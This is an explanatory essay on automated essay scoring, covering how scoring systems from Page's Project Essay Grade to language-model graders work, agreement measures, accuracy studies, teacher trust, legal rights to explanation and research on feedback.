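# Automated essay scores without reasons: teacher and student trust, and what explanations change

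## How automated essay scoring produces a trait score

Automated essay scoring software assigns an essay a score meant to match the one a trained human rater would give. Testing organizations adopted it to reduce the time and cost of marking large numbers of essays, and classroom writing programs now use it too. Some systems return a single overall score, called a holistic score. Others return trait scores, which rate separate qualities of the essay, such as organization or style. Many systems return only bare scores, meaning scores with no reasons attached, so the teacher who must justify a score and the student who must learn from it have only a number and a scale to work with.

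Developers usually start with several hundred or more essays that human raters have scored against a rubric, the written criteria for each score level. They then fit a model to those scores, adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs match the raters' scores as closely as possible. The model can then score new essays on the same scale. In most systems built this way, the model receives only the essays and the raters' scores, not the rubric.

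### The ASAP essays and their traits

The standard test material in much of the published research is a set of nearly 13,000 essays from the Automated Student Assessment Prize (ASAP), a competition that the data-science site Kaggle ran in 2012 with Hewlett Foundation money. Students wrote the essays in response to eight prompts. The original release had no trait scores for prompts 1 to 6, so *ASAP++* (Mathias and Bhattacharyya, 2018) added them. An annotator scored each essay for attributes such as content, word choice and organization, following the paper's published guidelines for each prompt.

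The table combines the essay counts and lengths from *A Neural Approach to Automated Essay Scoring* (Taghipour and Ng, 2016) with the traits listed in *Teach-to-Reason with Scoring* (Do, Ryu and Lee, 2025).

| Prompt | Essays | Average words | Overall scale | Trait scale | Traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,783 | 350 | 2–12 | 1–6 | content, organization, word choice, sentence fluency, conventions |
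| 2 | 1,800 | 350 | 1–6 | 1–6 | as for prompt 1 |
| 3 and 4 | 3,498 | 150 | 0–3 | 0–3 | content, prompt adherence, narrativity, language |
| 5 and 6 | 3,605 | 150 | 0–4 | 0–4 | as for prompts 3 and 4 |
| 7 | 1,569 | 250 | 0–30 | 0–6 | content, organization, style, conventions |
| 8 | 723 | 650 | 0–60 | 2–12 | content, organization, word choice, sentence fluency, conventions, voice |

"Conventions" covers spelling, grammar and punctuation, and "narrativity" is roughly how coherent a response is. The traits vary by task, so a machine that scores organization well on prompt 1 has no organization score to match on prompt 3.

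The collection's weaknesses carry over into any model fitted to it. For prompts 1 to 6, each essay's trait scores reflect one annotator's reading, so a model that matches them perfectly reproduces only that reading. *Critique of Mark D. Shermis & Ben Hamner*, an article in the *Journal of Writing Assessment*, challenges a 2012 study that found machine scores on such material as accurate as human ones. The article objects that half of the samples were short one-paragraph responses to reading passages and that the study never defined writing ability.

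### The patience essay

Prompt 7 asked students for a story about patience. One student answered in five sentences and 64 words, about a quarter of the average length for that prompt. The essay opens "Being patience is hard to do" and recalls an outing on which the writer's group got back to the bus first and had to wait for everyone else. It ends with the writer calm and patient until the others came. Do and colleagues reprint it with the scores that human raters gave:

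- Style: 3 out of 6
- Conventions: 4 out of 6
- Organization: 2 out of 6
- Content: 2 out of 6
- Overall: 11 out of 30

A machine that matched the raters exactly would show the student these five lines and stop.

Even as a record of human judgment, the lines leave out a good deal. Two raters marked each trait from 0 to 3, and the trait score is the sum of their marks. A 3 for Style therefore means that the raters disagreed, since two equal whole numbers cannot add up to 3. Most likely one found the language limited and the other found it adequate. The rubric for this prompt doubles the points for ideas, which brings the maximum to 30, but the recorded 11 is the plain sum of the four trait scores. Nobody could tell from the overall score alone that the doubling was left out. With it, the score would have been 13. Without it, no essay could score above 24, so "11 out of 30" makes the work look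 somewhat worse than the raters' marks do.

### Three generations of scorer

Ellis Page, an educational psychologist at the University of Connecticut, began the first such system, Project Essay Grade, in December 1964. Page (1967), in *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays*, distinguished the qualities a rater cares about from the things a computer of the time could count. He coined "trin" for an intrinsic quality, such as aptness of word choice, and "prox" for a measurable approximation to it, such as the proportion of uncommon words. In the first trial, at least four teachers independently judged each of 272 essays by students in grades 8 to 12. Clerks typed the essays onto punched cards, and a program counted 30 proxes in each, including commas, apostrophes, prepositions and average word length. A multiple regression then combined the counts into a grade,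 using a weighted sum with weights chosen to fit the teachers' judgments as closely as possible. The grades correlated with those judgments at 0.71. Under the heading "Which One is the Computer?", Page also printed the correlations among four teachers and the program from a further check on 138 essays.

Trait scores came soon after. Eight teachers rated each of 256 essays for ideas, organization, style, mechanics and creativity, and Page predicted all five traits from the same 30 counts. Organization had the lowest correlation, 0.62, which is still far better than guessing. Page acknowledged that his programs had "largely ignored order and sequence in the essays". An organization score from such a program therefore takes almost no account of how the writer arranged the essay. It predicts how teachers would rate the organization, using features that happen to accompany good organization in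 other students' essays.

Later counting systems measured things closer to the trait. *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2* (Attali and Burstein, 2006) describes a scorer from Educational Testing Service. The software first labels parts of the essay as introduction, thesis, main point, supporting idea or conclusion. Its organization measure then compares these labels with a minimum five-paragraph essay, which has an introduction, three body paragraphs that each pair a main point with support, and a conclusion. A fourth main point doesn't raise the measure. Attali and Burstein designed it for persuasive and informative writing, so a story about waiting for a bus would fit it badly.

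The grammar measure penalizes short essays even when they contain no errors. The program adds one to the number of errors before dividing by the number of words, because the statistics can't handle a rate of zero. A flawless essay of 64 words therefore gets an error rate of 1 in 64, which is worse than the 1 in 250 given to a flawless essay of 250 words.

Vendors of this generation of scorers differ in how much they disclose about what a score is based on. Attali and Burstein note that a rival product, IntelliMetric, used hundreds of undisclosed features, and that a later version of Page's program used dozens, most of them undisclosed. Their own short, published list is an improvement, but its features are still proxes. A student told that the words in an essay vary too little in length learns something about how the program scores essays, but not much about writing.

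Neural networks removed the need for the list. Taghipour and Ng gave their network only the words of the essay. The network turns each word into 50 numbers and passes the sequence through a recurrent layer, which carries information forward from word to word and produces 300 numbers at every position. It averages these over the whole essay and converts the average into one value between 0 and 1, which the program rescales to the prompt's score range. Word order affects the score, unlike in Page's system. However, the network has entries for only the 4,000 most frequent words in its training essays. It replaces every other word with the same "unknown" marker, so a rare, well-chosen word is treated the same as an unusual misspelling.

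Nobody decided what any of the 300 numbers should represent. This saved developers the work of designing features, but it also left them without terms for explaining a score. Taghipour and Ng's network gives overall scores. Later researchers built similar networks to score traits, and these have the same problem for every trait.

With a large language model, the kind of text-generating system behind chatbots, a teacher can put the rubric and the essay into the instructions and ask for scores, without fitting the model to human scores. The computation behind the score is much larger than Taghipour and Ng's and no easier to read, although this generation can seem the most open of the three because the model can also write out reasons. The score also may not follow the rubric. Tian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work*, ran a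 pilot in Washington State in which 19 teachers tried a language-model grader in their classes. One teacher had set an assessment worth 10 points and found some students marked out of 20. Another found that the grader had deducted points for things outside the rubric. These individual reports show that this happens in real classrooms, but not how often.

### Agreement as the target

Researchers judge all these systems mainly by how well their scores agree with human scores. Counting exact matches works poorly because it treats a one-point miss the same as a five-point miss, and a system can do well by giving every essay the most common score. The official measure for ASAP is quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), which corrects for chance agreement and penalizes large disagreements more than small ones.

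Taghipour and Ng set out the calculation. Take a human score *i* and a machine score *j* on a scale with *N* possible scores. The cost of that disagreement is

W(i,j) = (i − j)² / (N − 1)²

Let O(i,j) be the number of essays that actually received *i* from the human and *j* from the machine. Let E(i,j) be the number to expect if chance alone had paired the two sets of scores. Then

QWK = 1 − Σ W(i,j) O(i,j) / Σ W(i,j) E(i,j)

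where both sums run over every combination of scores. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

Suppose a human gives four essays the scores 1, 2, 3 and 3, and a machine gives the same essays 1, 2, 2 and 3. They differ by one point on the third essay, so the observed squared disagreement is 1. The expected disagreement comes from pairing every human score with every machine score. The squared differences over these 16 pairs add up to 20, which is divided by the number of essays to give 5. The divisor (N − 1)², where N is the number of possible scores, is left out because it cancels in the ratio. Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) is therefore 1 − 1/5 = 0.8.

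If the machine had given the third essay a 1, the observed disagreement would have been 4 and the expected disagreement 6.5, and QWK would have dropped to about 0.38. A machine that gave all four essays a 2 would never miss by more than a point, but its QWK would be 0.

On this scale, Taghipour and Ng's best combination of networks averaged 0.761 across the eight prompts, compared with 0.705 for the best version of a feature-based system. Do and colleagues asked Llama 3.1-70B, a general-purpose language model from 2024, for trait scores and reasons without guidance from human scores, and it averaged 0.40. A model about a hundredth of its size, which they had fitted to the human trait scores, reached 0.71.

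QWK is calculated only from scores, and so is the mean squared error that Taghipour and Ng's network minimizes in training, which is the average squared gap between the machine's score and the human's. If two models both give the patience essay a 2 for Organization, one because the story stops before anything happens and the other because the essay is only 64 words long, they get the same credit on both measures. The second model is plausible. Attali and Burstein cite a common finding that a scorer that considers only length can agree with human raters almost as well as the raters agree with one another, and they reject such a scorer as plainly invalid. Neither measure rewards a model for giving reasons or for having good ones, so developers who want reasons have to build them in separately.

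### What an explanation could be an explanation of

Someone who asks for reasons may want a justification, which explains why an essay received its score, or revision feedback, which is advice on how to revise the writing. Do and colleagues separate the two. For the patience essay, a justification of the 2 for Organization would point to what in those five sentences kept the score from being a 3 or a 4. Revision feedback might tell the student to describe the wait itself before saying how calm it was. That advice could be good even if it had no connection with the score, and the student could read an accurate justification and still not know what to do next.

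Attali and Burstein describe Criterion as an online writing service in which e-rater supplies the score and a separate set of writing analysis tools comments on grammar, style and missing parts of the argument. The score and the comments share some measurements, because several e-rater features count the errors that the tools flag. But a student cannot tell from a comment on a very long sentence how much, if at all, that sentence lowered the score.

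Explanations also differ in how much they cover. A system-wide explanation describes how a scorer treats essays in general. Examples include Attali and Burstein's published list of features and Page's table of regression weights, which showed that essay length and variation in word length counted for more than any of the other 28 proxes. A single-score explanation accounts for one number on one essay. When the scorer is a weighted sum, anyone with the weights and the essay's counts can multiply them to find what each count contributed. This doesn't work for neural networks and language models, because the effect of a sentence can depend on everything around it, so researchers have had to devise separate methods for explaining their individual scores. A system-wide explanation may satisfy a school district choosing a product, but a student asking about the 2 for Organization wants a single-score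 explanation. The student will probably ask a teacher, who has seen only the same five numbers.

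## Why teachers hesitate to use a score they cannot check

A teacher who receives a machine's score for an essay has to decide whether it is right, correct it if it is wrong, defend it to the student or a parent, and plan teaching from it. A score without reasons makes each of these tasks harder, even when it matches the human raters' score, as it would if a program gave the patience essay a 2 out of 6 for Organization.

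To decide whether the 2 is right, the teacher has to mark the essay against the rubric independently. If the teacher gives it a 4, it still isn't clear which score is wrong. The program may have missed that the ending returns to the idea in the opening, or the teacher may have been kind to a student who usually writes less. If the program gave a reason, such as "the story has no ending", the teacher could at least check it against the last sentence. Without a reason, checking the score means marking the essay again, which is the work the school bought the software to save. In *The risks of letting AI mark assessments and give feedback*, Copeland (2026) calculates that reading fifty 1,500-word economics essays once and writing 200 words of feedback on each comes to 85,000 words for a single assignment. A teacher who checks every score given without a reason still has to read 75,000 of those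 words.

A teacher can correct one score quickly, but finding out whether the same mistake affects other essays takes longer because the teacher needs to know its cause. *I Built an AI Grading Tool* (Swanson, 2026) describes an easy case from a US engineering classroom. The tool sometimes took points off for work it had missed, nearly always because a screenshot left out part of the page or the student had written too lightly. Swanson looked at the work and gave the points back. A harder case would be a program that marked the patience essay down for being only 64 words long, because the score of 2 would not show the reason. The teacher might raise that score but leave every other short essay in the class marked down for the same reason.

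Students do ask teachers to defend automated scores. In Tian and colleagues' Washington State pilot, an 11th-grade English teacher reported that students were confused to find very positive feedback next to a low score. They asked whether the grade was accurate "and what it really meant". A teacher who rereads the essay and agrees with the score can give reasons for it, but these are the teacher's own, and the program may have reached the score in quite a different way.

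Teachers face the same difficulty when they plan lessons for a whole class. If half the students get a 2 for Organization, the cause might be stories without endings, events out of order or missing paragraph breaks, and each would call for a different lesson. A teacher could probably find the cause by reading a handful of the essays, so this is the easiest of the four gaps to fill. But if the scores came from a counting program like Page's, the low ones might have little to do with how the students arranged their stories.

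### How accurate current scorers are

These concerns matter because scores can be wrong, and the language models that researchers tested on university essays in 2026 fell well short of being right nearly every time. In *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments* (August 2026), Kay, Rutherford and colleagues had two versions of ChatGPT mark 50 first-year bioscience essays of about 1,500 words. One academic had already marked each essay on seven criteria, using a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers instructed each model in four ways. Two supplied only the rubric and the essays, and the other two added human marks as examples, with or without the marker's feedback.

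The human marks averaged 66.1. Seven of the eight combinations of model and instructions averaged higher, although one of these was too close to the human average to count as a real difference. The two largest gaps were just over 7 marks, enough to raise the average essay from an Upper Second to a First, the top class of a British degree. The eighth combination averaged 3.6 marks lower than the human marks. Adding human marks as examples helped only modestly and inconsistently.

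The models squeezed the marks together, which would be harder for a university to correct than plain generosity. It could correct generosity by taking a few marks off everyone. The researchers estimate that a model would give about 66 to an essay the human marker gave 50, and about 67 to one the human gave 80, so a gap of 30 marks shrinks to roughly one. A second human marker would probably have given marks closer to the middle too, because an unusually high or low mark partly reflects who gave it, but hardly by that much. Kay and colleagues accept that a consensus of several human marks would have been a better comparison.

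Averages also hide errors that run in opposite directions. The models' overall marks for single essays ranged from 24 below the human mark to 21 above it. If one student gets 20 marks too many and another gets 20 too few, the two errors cancel out in the class average. Errors also cancel out within each essay when seven criterion marks are combined into a total. On the organization criterion, the marks ranged from 37 below the human mark to 40 above it. The separate marks, which a teacher would need for planning lessons, were therefore less reliable than the total.

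OPRAISE's *AI in University Assessment*, a 2026 report on a larger trial, found the same squeezing in newer models. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash each marked 761 psychology essays that 125 students at three UK universities had written for formal assessments. The researchers tried 27 forms of instruction on each model, kept the best one and combined the three models' marks into a weighted average, which the table compares with the official human marks. "Same band" is the share of essays for which both marks fell in the same degree class (First, Upper Second, Lower Second, Third or Fail).

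| University | Essays | Same band | Average gap in marks | QWK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 133 | 63% | 5.2 | 0.61 |
| Nottingham | 172 | 53% | 5.2 | 0.42 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 456 | 35% | 8.3 | 0.33 |

At Cambridge, the agreement was close to what the researchers would expect between two human markers, but it was lower at the other two universities. This difference shows that one university's results are a poor guide to another's. The figures may also slightly overstate the agreement, because the team used a fifth of the same essays to choose the models' instructions.

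Even at the best match rate in the table, a class of 50 would have 18 or 19 essays placed in a different band from the one a human marker chose, and the teacher could not tell from the marks which ones they were. At Manchester Metropolitan the number would be 32 or 33. Match rates help a university decide whether to use a system, but they don't show a teacher whether a particular mark is wrong. Wrong marks are also harder to spot because the scores are squeezed together, so a strong essay and a weak one can both get an unremarkable mark in the 60s.

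Teachers can't tell whether a score is right by running the program again. When the OPRAISE team had Gemini re-mark 100 essays over five days, 99% of the marks were identical, so a wrong mark would usually come back unchanged. A second model is not much of a check either. The agreement between each pair of models (QWK above 0.74) was higher than the agreement between the models' combined mark and human markers at any of the three universities. All three models pulled marks toward the middle, and averaging their marks didn't correct this.

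The models may compress the range of marks more consistently than they mark generously. In the OPRAISE data, they scored essays that humans gave 50 several marks higher on average, and essays that humans gave 75 several marks lower. Model and human marks matched in the upper 50s to low 60s. Whether a model looks lenient overall therefore depends partly on how many of the essays are weak.

Nobody has established why the models do this. Kay and colleagues suspect the cause is rubrics whose top levels differ by a single word, such as "excellent" and "outstanding". Experienced markers know what such words mean in practice, but a model may have too little information to tell them apart. *Criterion-referenceability determines LLM-as-a-judge validity across physics assessment formats* (Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) likewise links the validity of a model's marks to how far markers can judge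 the work against explicit criteria. If that is right, the models will do worst on qualities such as style and voice, where a teacher would also find it hardest to prove a score wrong.

### Nonsense essays with good scores

Les Perelman, a writing scholar who taught at MIT and died in November 2025, spent years showing that an essay could earn a good score for bad reasons. In 2005 he examined sample essays that human markers had scored for the SAT, the US college admissions test. He found that scores rose closely with length and that factual errors did not lower them. In 2012 he showed that e-rater, the Educational Testing Service's scoring program, could score long, pretentious essays above well-written ones. Two years later he worked with students from MIT and Harvard on the Basic Automatic B.S. Essay Language Generator, or BABEL, which produced nonsense essays that scoring programs rated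 well. He concluded that the programs "cannot tell gibberish from lucid writing".

The demonstrations worked because those programs scored things they could count, such as long words, uncommon words and complicated sentences, which an essay can contain without making any sense. A school that relied on the score would miss the nonsense that a teacher would notice at once on reading a BABEL essay. Perelman later wrote a report on automated scoring for the teachers' union in New South Wales. His work was a major factor in the January 2018 decision by Australia's governments to drop a plan for automated scoring of the national writing test.

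Language models use much more of an essay than a list of counts, but a weaker form of the old fault remains. The OPRAISE team measured each essay's length, range of vocabulary, sentence complexity and use of connecting language. All four had a small but statistically significant relationship with the models' marks, with longer and more elaborate essays scoring slightly higher, and almost no relationship with the human marks. The team tested only genuine student essays, so the result doesn't show whether gibberish would pass.

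Christodoulou and Wheadon (2026), in *The black box of AI assessment*, report on AI judges at No More Marking, the assessment company where they work. Christodoulou has looked for ways to get an undeserved top mark and has not yet found a systematic one. Her search was informal and she has a stake in the product, so it is weaker evidence than an outside attack like Perelman's. Still, anyone who expects BABEL's success to carry over to current models would need new evidence.

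### What educators ask for

There is less research on what educators want than on accuracy, and much of it comes from small groups. *The X-AIssessment Assistant*, by Keulemans, Meller and colleagues, cites a study by Schlippe and colleagues that found educators strongly want explanations. In their own project at KU Leuven in Belgium, Keulemans and Meller's team studied what the explanations should look like. They built a prototype for marking short essays in which students in a first-year course argue for and against a statement about teaching. The prototype uses GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to score each rubric criterion separately and write a short explanation of each score.

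Two groups of specialists shaped the design before any teaching staff saw this version. In May 2025, eight experts in learning technology asked for explanations that drew on the course materials, and for information on how certain the model was and how well it had performed. In November, seven experts in human-computer interaction asked for the model's certainty to be shown as a picture instead of a number. They also wanted the teacher to confirm each criterion separately, to make it harder to approve everything without checking.

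The resulting screen gives a written explanation that the teacher can check, with links to the course texts it draws on. A small graph shows how certain the score is, and clicking it brings up notes on where human judgment matters most, so a teacher short of time knows where to look first. Buttons beside each criterion let the teacher accept or change the score. A separate quality report compares the AI's scores with human scores from earlier years.

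Seven teaching assistants in educational sciences then tried the prototype in a single session. The scores and explanations were real model output, although the system was not fully working. Four worried about workload because the explanations, though short individually, took too long to read together. One participant objected that "you need to read a lot more". All seven agreed that they wouldn't adopt a tool that took longer than marking by hand. Two saw grading as a core part of a teacher's job. Five suggested adding feedback for students, and one of them wanted the teacher to score first and the AI second.

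Three of the seven participants liked the tool for criteria such as language and referencing style, but wanted a person to judge the content. One said of the scores for language and style, "You can almost blindly accept it." According to the quality report, however, the AI's scores had agreed with human scores less well on language than on content. The three kept their preference even after the researchers told them this. Seven people from one field can't establish how common this is, but their responses show that a teacher can have the relevant evidence and still trust the system where it is weaker. Controlled experiments have also found that teachers let wrong AI marks stand.

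An explanation also has to match the score it accompanies. Thirteen of the 19 teachers in Tian and colleagues' pilot returned surveys about the AI's written feedback. With each teacher weighted equally, 57% of responses called the feedback clear and actionable, 24% called it vague or unhelpful, and 18% called it incorrect or misleading. A marine biology teacher found the comments fairly accurate but saw no consistency in how the tool assigned numbers to them. A teacher in that position can't use the comments to defend the grade. *A User-Centered Design Approach to Evaluating the Usability of Automated Essay Scoring*, a Virginia Tech study based on surveys, interviews and a focus group with students and graders, points to similar concerns and includes clear, actionable explanations among its criteria for judging a scoring system.

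Some reluctance comes from distrust of universities more than from missing explanations. OPRAISE held nine focus groups with 14 staff and 11 students, and found that trust between staff, students and universities was already low. Staff suspected that universities would use AI marking to cut jobs, and better explanations of scores would do little to ease that fear. Some participants agreed that the name "a specialised marking tool" might inspire more confidence than "AI marking". Changing the name would not make scores easier to check, so confidence in a system is a poor guide to whether it is trustworthy.

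### The case for scores without reasons

Christodoulou and Wheadon come close to arguing that reasons may not be necessary if a scorer has a good enough record. No More Marking uses comparative judgment, in which a judge, now sometimes an AI model, looks at two pieces of writing and picks the better one. Combining many such decisions statistically places every piece on a common scale. Christodoulou and Wheadon concede that nobody may ever fully understand how a model reaches a decision, and base their case on its results.

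The AI judges agree with one another more than human judges do. On creative writing, two humans pick the same piece about 85% of the time, and an AI judge and a human about 82–83%. When the company split schools between AI and human judges, pupils' results were about equally consistent from one session to the next under both. In a set of Australian schools, the AI judges' results also followed the growth curve from earlier research, with writing improving quickly at first and then more slowly.

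These checks are useful, but a judge could pass each of them while deciding on bad grounds. Pupils write more as they get older, so a judge that went mainly by length might still produce a believable growth curve. Attali and Burstein noted that a scorer based on length alone can also agree well with human scores. Christodoulou and Wheadon themselves give essay length as an example of something a machine could measure reliably but meaninglessly.

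Their best evidence against that possibility comes from reading individual pieces. After every assessment, Christodoulou reviews the largest disagreements between human and AI judges. Most involve a human who pressed the wrong button or was misled by bad handwriting. If length were driving the AI's decisions, long, empty pieces ought to turn up in that review. But the review can't catch mistakes that the human and the AI share. It also needs human judgments for comparison, and the company keeps some in its process for now.

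Christodoulou also suggested in a 2020 book that human markers may be as much of a black box as the machines. The patience essay supports this, since the record contains no explanation from either rater for its Style score of 3. A university student who gets a mark with one line of comment learns little more about the reasons for it. Human essay marks also vary considerably between markers, which is partly why Kay and colleagues wanted a consensus mark.

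Participants in the OPRAISE focus groups tolerated and sometimes welcomed variation between human markers, but were less willing to accept it from AI. There is a case for treating the two differently. A student meets many markers during a degree, and one marker's severity can partly offset another's generosity. If one model marks everything, its errors don't cancel in the same way. A model that underrates excellent essays, for example, would lower nearly every mark of a student who consistently writes them. A teacher who marked an essay can also reread it when a student objects and change the mark. The teacher takes responsibility for the result, though their explanation may not fully account for the original decision.

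Whether a good track record can make up for missing reasons depends on how the scores are used. A school can use the AI judges' results to check whether its 10-year-olds write better than they did last year without explaining any single decision, because errors on individual pieces largely average out. Averaging doesn't help a teacher with one disputed grade.

### Disputed scores and the duty to explain

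In 2024, two days of field trips left Swanson with about 450 ungraded assignments, which led to the grading tool. One feature could send a student an AI-written grade and comment before any teacher had seen them. A student then thanked Swanson for an encouraging comment that Swanson had neither written nor seen. Although the comment was accurate and had moved the student to redo the work, Swanson removed the feature in April 2026 and now reviews every grade and comment before a student receives it. If a student contests a grade, the teacher marks the work again by hand.

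Swanson has noticed that students are much quicker to say the AI got something wrong than to say it of a teacher. Students got points restored for cut-off screenshots through such complaints. Critics of machine scores seldom mention this advantage, but it depends on the student having grounds for a complaint. A student can easily spot the mistake when the AI deducts points for a page they know is there, but has nothing so definite to point to when it gives them a 2 for Organization.

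European law gives students some right to an explanation, although it is narrower than many descriptions suggest. OPRAISE mentions a right to explanation under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, which also has a UK version. Abu-Rasheed and Roddeck (2026), in *XAI as Compliance and Design Strategy for Automated Grading Systems*, point out that the article covers only decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Where it applies, students can ask for a human to step in, give their view and contest the decision, and the institution must provide "meaningful information about the logic involved". The article generally does not cover a decision if a teacher formally confirms the machine's recommended score. A teacher who approves a whole class's scores without reading the essays could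 remove this protection from the students.

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act goes further and treats many grading systems as high-risk, though the EU is still phasing in the duties for that category. The developer must give schools the information they need to interpret the system's output, and people must be able to oversee the system and intervene. Article 86 gives a person the right to an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk system's output significantly affects them. A teacher's confirmation of the score can cancel the right to an explanation under the GDPR, but not under Article 86, because the decision need only be based on the system's output.

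Abu-Rasheed and Roddeck note that under the Act, a developer can take a listed system out of the high-risk category by judging for itself that the system poses no significant risk or doesn't materially influence decisions. The Act also doesn't specify what form an explanation must take or how detailed it must be. Abu-Rasheed and Roddeck expect some institutions to do the minimum, and others to release a lot of information that doesn't help students understand their grades.

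## What learners need from feedback that a number does not give

A student can accept a score as fair and still not know how to write a better essay. This happens with human markers too. In *Formative assessment and the design of instructional systems*, Sadler (1989) asked why students who regularly get accurate judgments of their work may still improve little or not at all, and argued that a judgment helps only students who can act on it.

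### Closing the gap

Sadler, following Ramaprasad, defines feedback as information about the gap between the level a person has reached and the level they are aiming for, but only if someone uses it to change the gap. He calls a mark that is recorded in a gradebook and changes nothing "dangling data". To close the gap, a student has to know what good work looks like, compare their own work with it, and act to bring the two closer. Sadler argues that a writer needs to do all three at once, while writing. He thinks a summary grade is often "too deeply coded" to lead to action, and may draw attention away from the judgments behind it.

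Good organization is harder to recognize than good spelling. Sadler calls a criterion "fuzzy" when it changes gradually from one level to the next, and students learn what such a criterion means mostly from examples. He recommends pairing a written description of each level with several pieces of work at that level, so students see that good work can take more than one form.

*The Power of Feedback* (Hattie and Timperley, 2007), a widely cited review, presents similar ideas as three questions that feedback should answer: "Where am I going?", "How am I going?" and "Where to next?" The patience essay's 2 out of 6 for Organization partly answers "How am I going?" The student can see that the raters scored Organization low, and lower than Conventions, which got a 4. The score answers "Where am I going?" only by showing that the scale stops at 6. A copy of the rubric would help with that question,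 but two or three well-organized stories about patience would probably help more. The score doesn't answer "Where to next?" for the student, or for a teacher trying to plan a lesson from it.

Hattie and Timperley also sort feedback by what it is about: the task ("describe the wait for the bus"), the process ("list the events in order before you draft"), how students check their own work ("reread each sentence and ask what it adds") or the student as a person ("you are a great student"). They judge the last kind least effective. A trait score is feedback about the task, but a student may well read a 2 as a judgment of their ability.

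They also warn about feedback that misses the goal of the lesson. In their example, a class is trying to create a mood in a story but gets comments on presentation, spelling and quantity. A score from a program that relies on length and error counts could have the same fault, and the student would have no way to notice.

### Experiments with grades and comments

Ellis Page ran one of the early experiments on this question in 74 classrooms in 1958, several years before he programmed a computer to grade essays. According to an account in the education magazine Phi Delta Kappan, students who got a standard comment with their grade did better afterwards than students who got only a score and grade, and students who got individual comments did better still.

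Butler and Nisan (1986), in *Effects of No Feedback, Task-Related Comments, and Grades on Intrinsic Motivation*, compared grades with comments alone. They gave 261 sixth-grade pupils in Israel two tasks in each of three sessions. One task was mainly about quantity, such as making words from the letters of a longer word, and the other called for original ideas, such as new uses for an object. After each of the first two sessions, some classes got a one-sentence comment on each task, some numerical grades, and some their booklets back unmarked.

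On the ideas task, the average score of pupils who received comments rose from 24.9 in the first session to 32.6 in the third. The average fell from 25.0 to 17.1 with grades and from 24.2 to 15.1 with no feedback, so grades had no measurable benefit. Grades did help on the word task, where the average rose from 39.8 to 52.6, close to the 55.5 that pupils with comments reached. With no feedback, it fell from 40.0 to 29.5.

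Two years later, Butler (1988), in *Enhancing and Undermining Intrinsic Motivation*, added a group that got both a grade and a comment. She assigned 12 fifth- and sixth-grade classes to the three kinds of feedback and analysed the results of 132 pupils, half from the top quarter of their class and half from the bottom quarter. Each comment named something the pupil had done adequately and suggested an improvement, such as thinking of longer words. The grades, from 40 to 99, showed how each pupil compared with classmates. In the last session, the pupils knew nobody would mark their work.

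| Feedback | Pupils | Word task, first to last session | Ideas task, first to last session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments | High achievers | 18.8 to 24.3 | 19.4 to 25.0 |
| Comments | Low achievers | 10.1 to 13.5 | 10.3 to 14.3 |
| Grades | High achievers | 19.6 to 16.5 | 19.7 to 14.9 |
| Grades | Low achievers | 9.9 to 8.6 | 10.3 to 8.5 |
| Both | High achievers | 19.6 to 11.8 | 18.7 to 15.0 |
| Both | Low achievers | 9.6 to 5.8 | 10.1 to 9.2 |

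Only the pupils who got comments without grades improved. Butler gives no effect sizes, but her averages and standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores spread) allow a rough calculation. In the last session, pupils with comments scored about 0.7 to 1.7 standard deviations higher than pupils with grades, depending on the task and the achievement level.

The pupils who got both seem to have paid little attention to the comment. Only 45% could recall any part of it. Of those whose comment suggested more long words, 35% wrote more long words in the last session, but so did 25% of those whose comment suggested more short words. Among pupils who got comments alone, 92% of those told to write more long words did so.

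A gap of 1.7 standard deviations is very large for a couple of one-sentence comments, and there are reasons to doubt that essay writing would show one nearly as large. The comments directly addressed what the experimenters were going to count. Butler assigned whole classes, only four to each kind of feedback, but analysed the pupils as if each were independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are. The experiment lasted three days at most. Her grades also ranked pupils against one another, whereas a rubric score is supposed to compare an essay with written criteria.

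Page's and Butler's studies also disagree about whether adding a comment to a grade helps. It did in Page's classrooms, but in Butler's experiment, pupils who received both did no better than pupils who received only a grade, and they did worse on the word task. For Criterion and similar writing services, which show students a score and comments together, this is the most important disagreement between the studies, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to settle it. Teachers often hear that they should give comments and no grades. Guskey (2019), in *Grades Versus Comments*, points out that people who give this advice typically cite Butler's 1988 study, but one experiment with word puzzles is limited evidence for it.

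*A meta-analysis on the impact of grades and comments on academic motivation* (Koenka, Linnenbrink-Garcia and colleagues, 2021), a broader synthesis of studies from elementary and secondary schools, supports part of the advice. Students who got grades had lower achievement and less healthy motivation than students who got comments. They had higher achievement than students who got no feedback, but lower motivation. A bare grade therefore seems to help learning, though less than a comment does, and to reduce motivation.

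### How much feedback helps, and when it does harm

*The effects of feedback interventions on performance* (Kluger and DeNisi, 1996) pooled 607 effects and found that feedback raised performance by 0.41 standard deviations on average. But more than a third of the effects were negative, meaning that people who got feedback did worse than people who did not. Kluger and DeNisi showed that neither chance variation between samples nor whether the feedback was positive or negative could account for this.

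Hattie and Timperley count 470 effects from the same analysis and report that 32% were negative. They also list conditions under which the average effect was larger or smaller, several of which are relevant to essay scores.

| Comparison | Average effect | Average effect otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback shows change since earlier attempts | 0.55 | 0.28 |
| Task is very complex, compared with not complex | 0.03 | 0.55 |
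| Feedback strongly threatens self-esteem, compared with little threat | 0.08 | 0.47 |
| Feedback includes praise | 0.09 | 0.34 |
| Feedback comes from a computer | 0.41 | 0.23 |

Feedback on complex tasks made almost no difference on average, which is discouraging because writing an essay is about as complex as schoolwork gets. These figures compare different studies, many of them done outside classrooms, so something other than complexity may explain part of the gap. The row on computers gives no reason to think that feedback works worse when it comes from a machine, though the machines studied date from 1996 or earlier.

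Hattie and Timperley's own average was much higher, at 0.79, which made feedback look like one of the strongest influences on school achievement. Wisniewski, Zierer and Hattie (2020), in *The Power of Feedback Revisited*, explain why it was probably too high. Hattie had averaged the results of whole meta-analyses, giving small ones the same weight as large ones and counting some studies more than once. When the three researchers went back to the individual studies, 435 of them with more than 61,000 participants, the average fell to 0.48. Even that may be too high, because they included studies that compared students before and after feedback with no control group.

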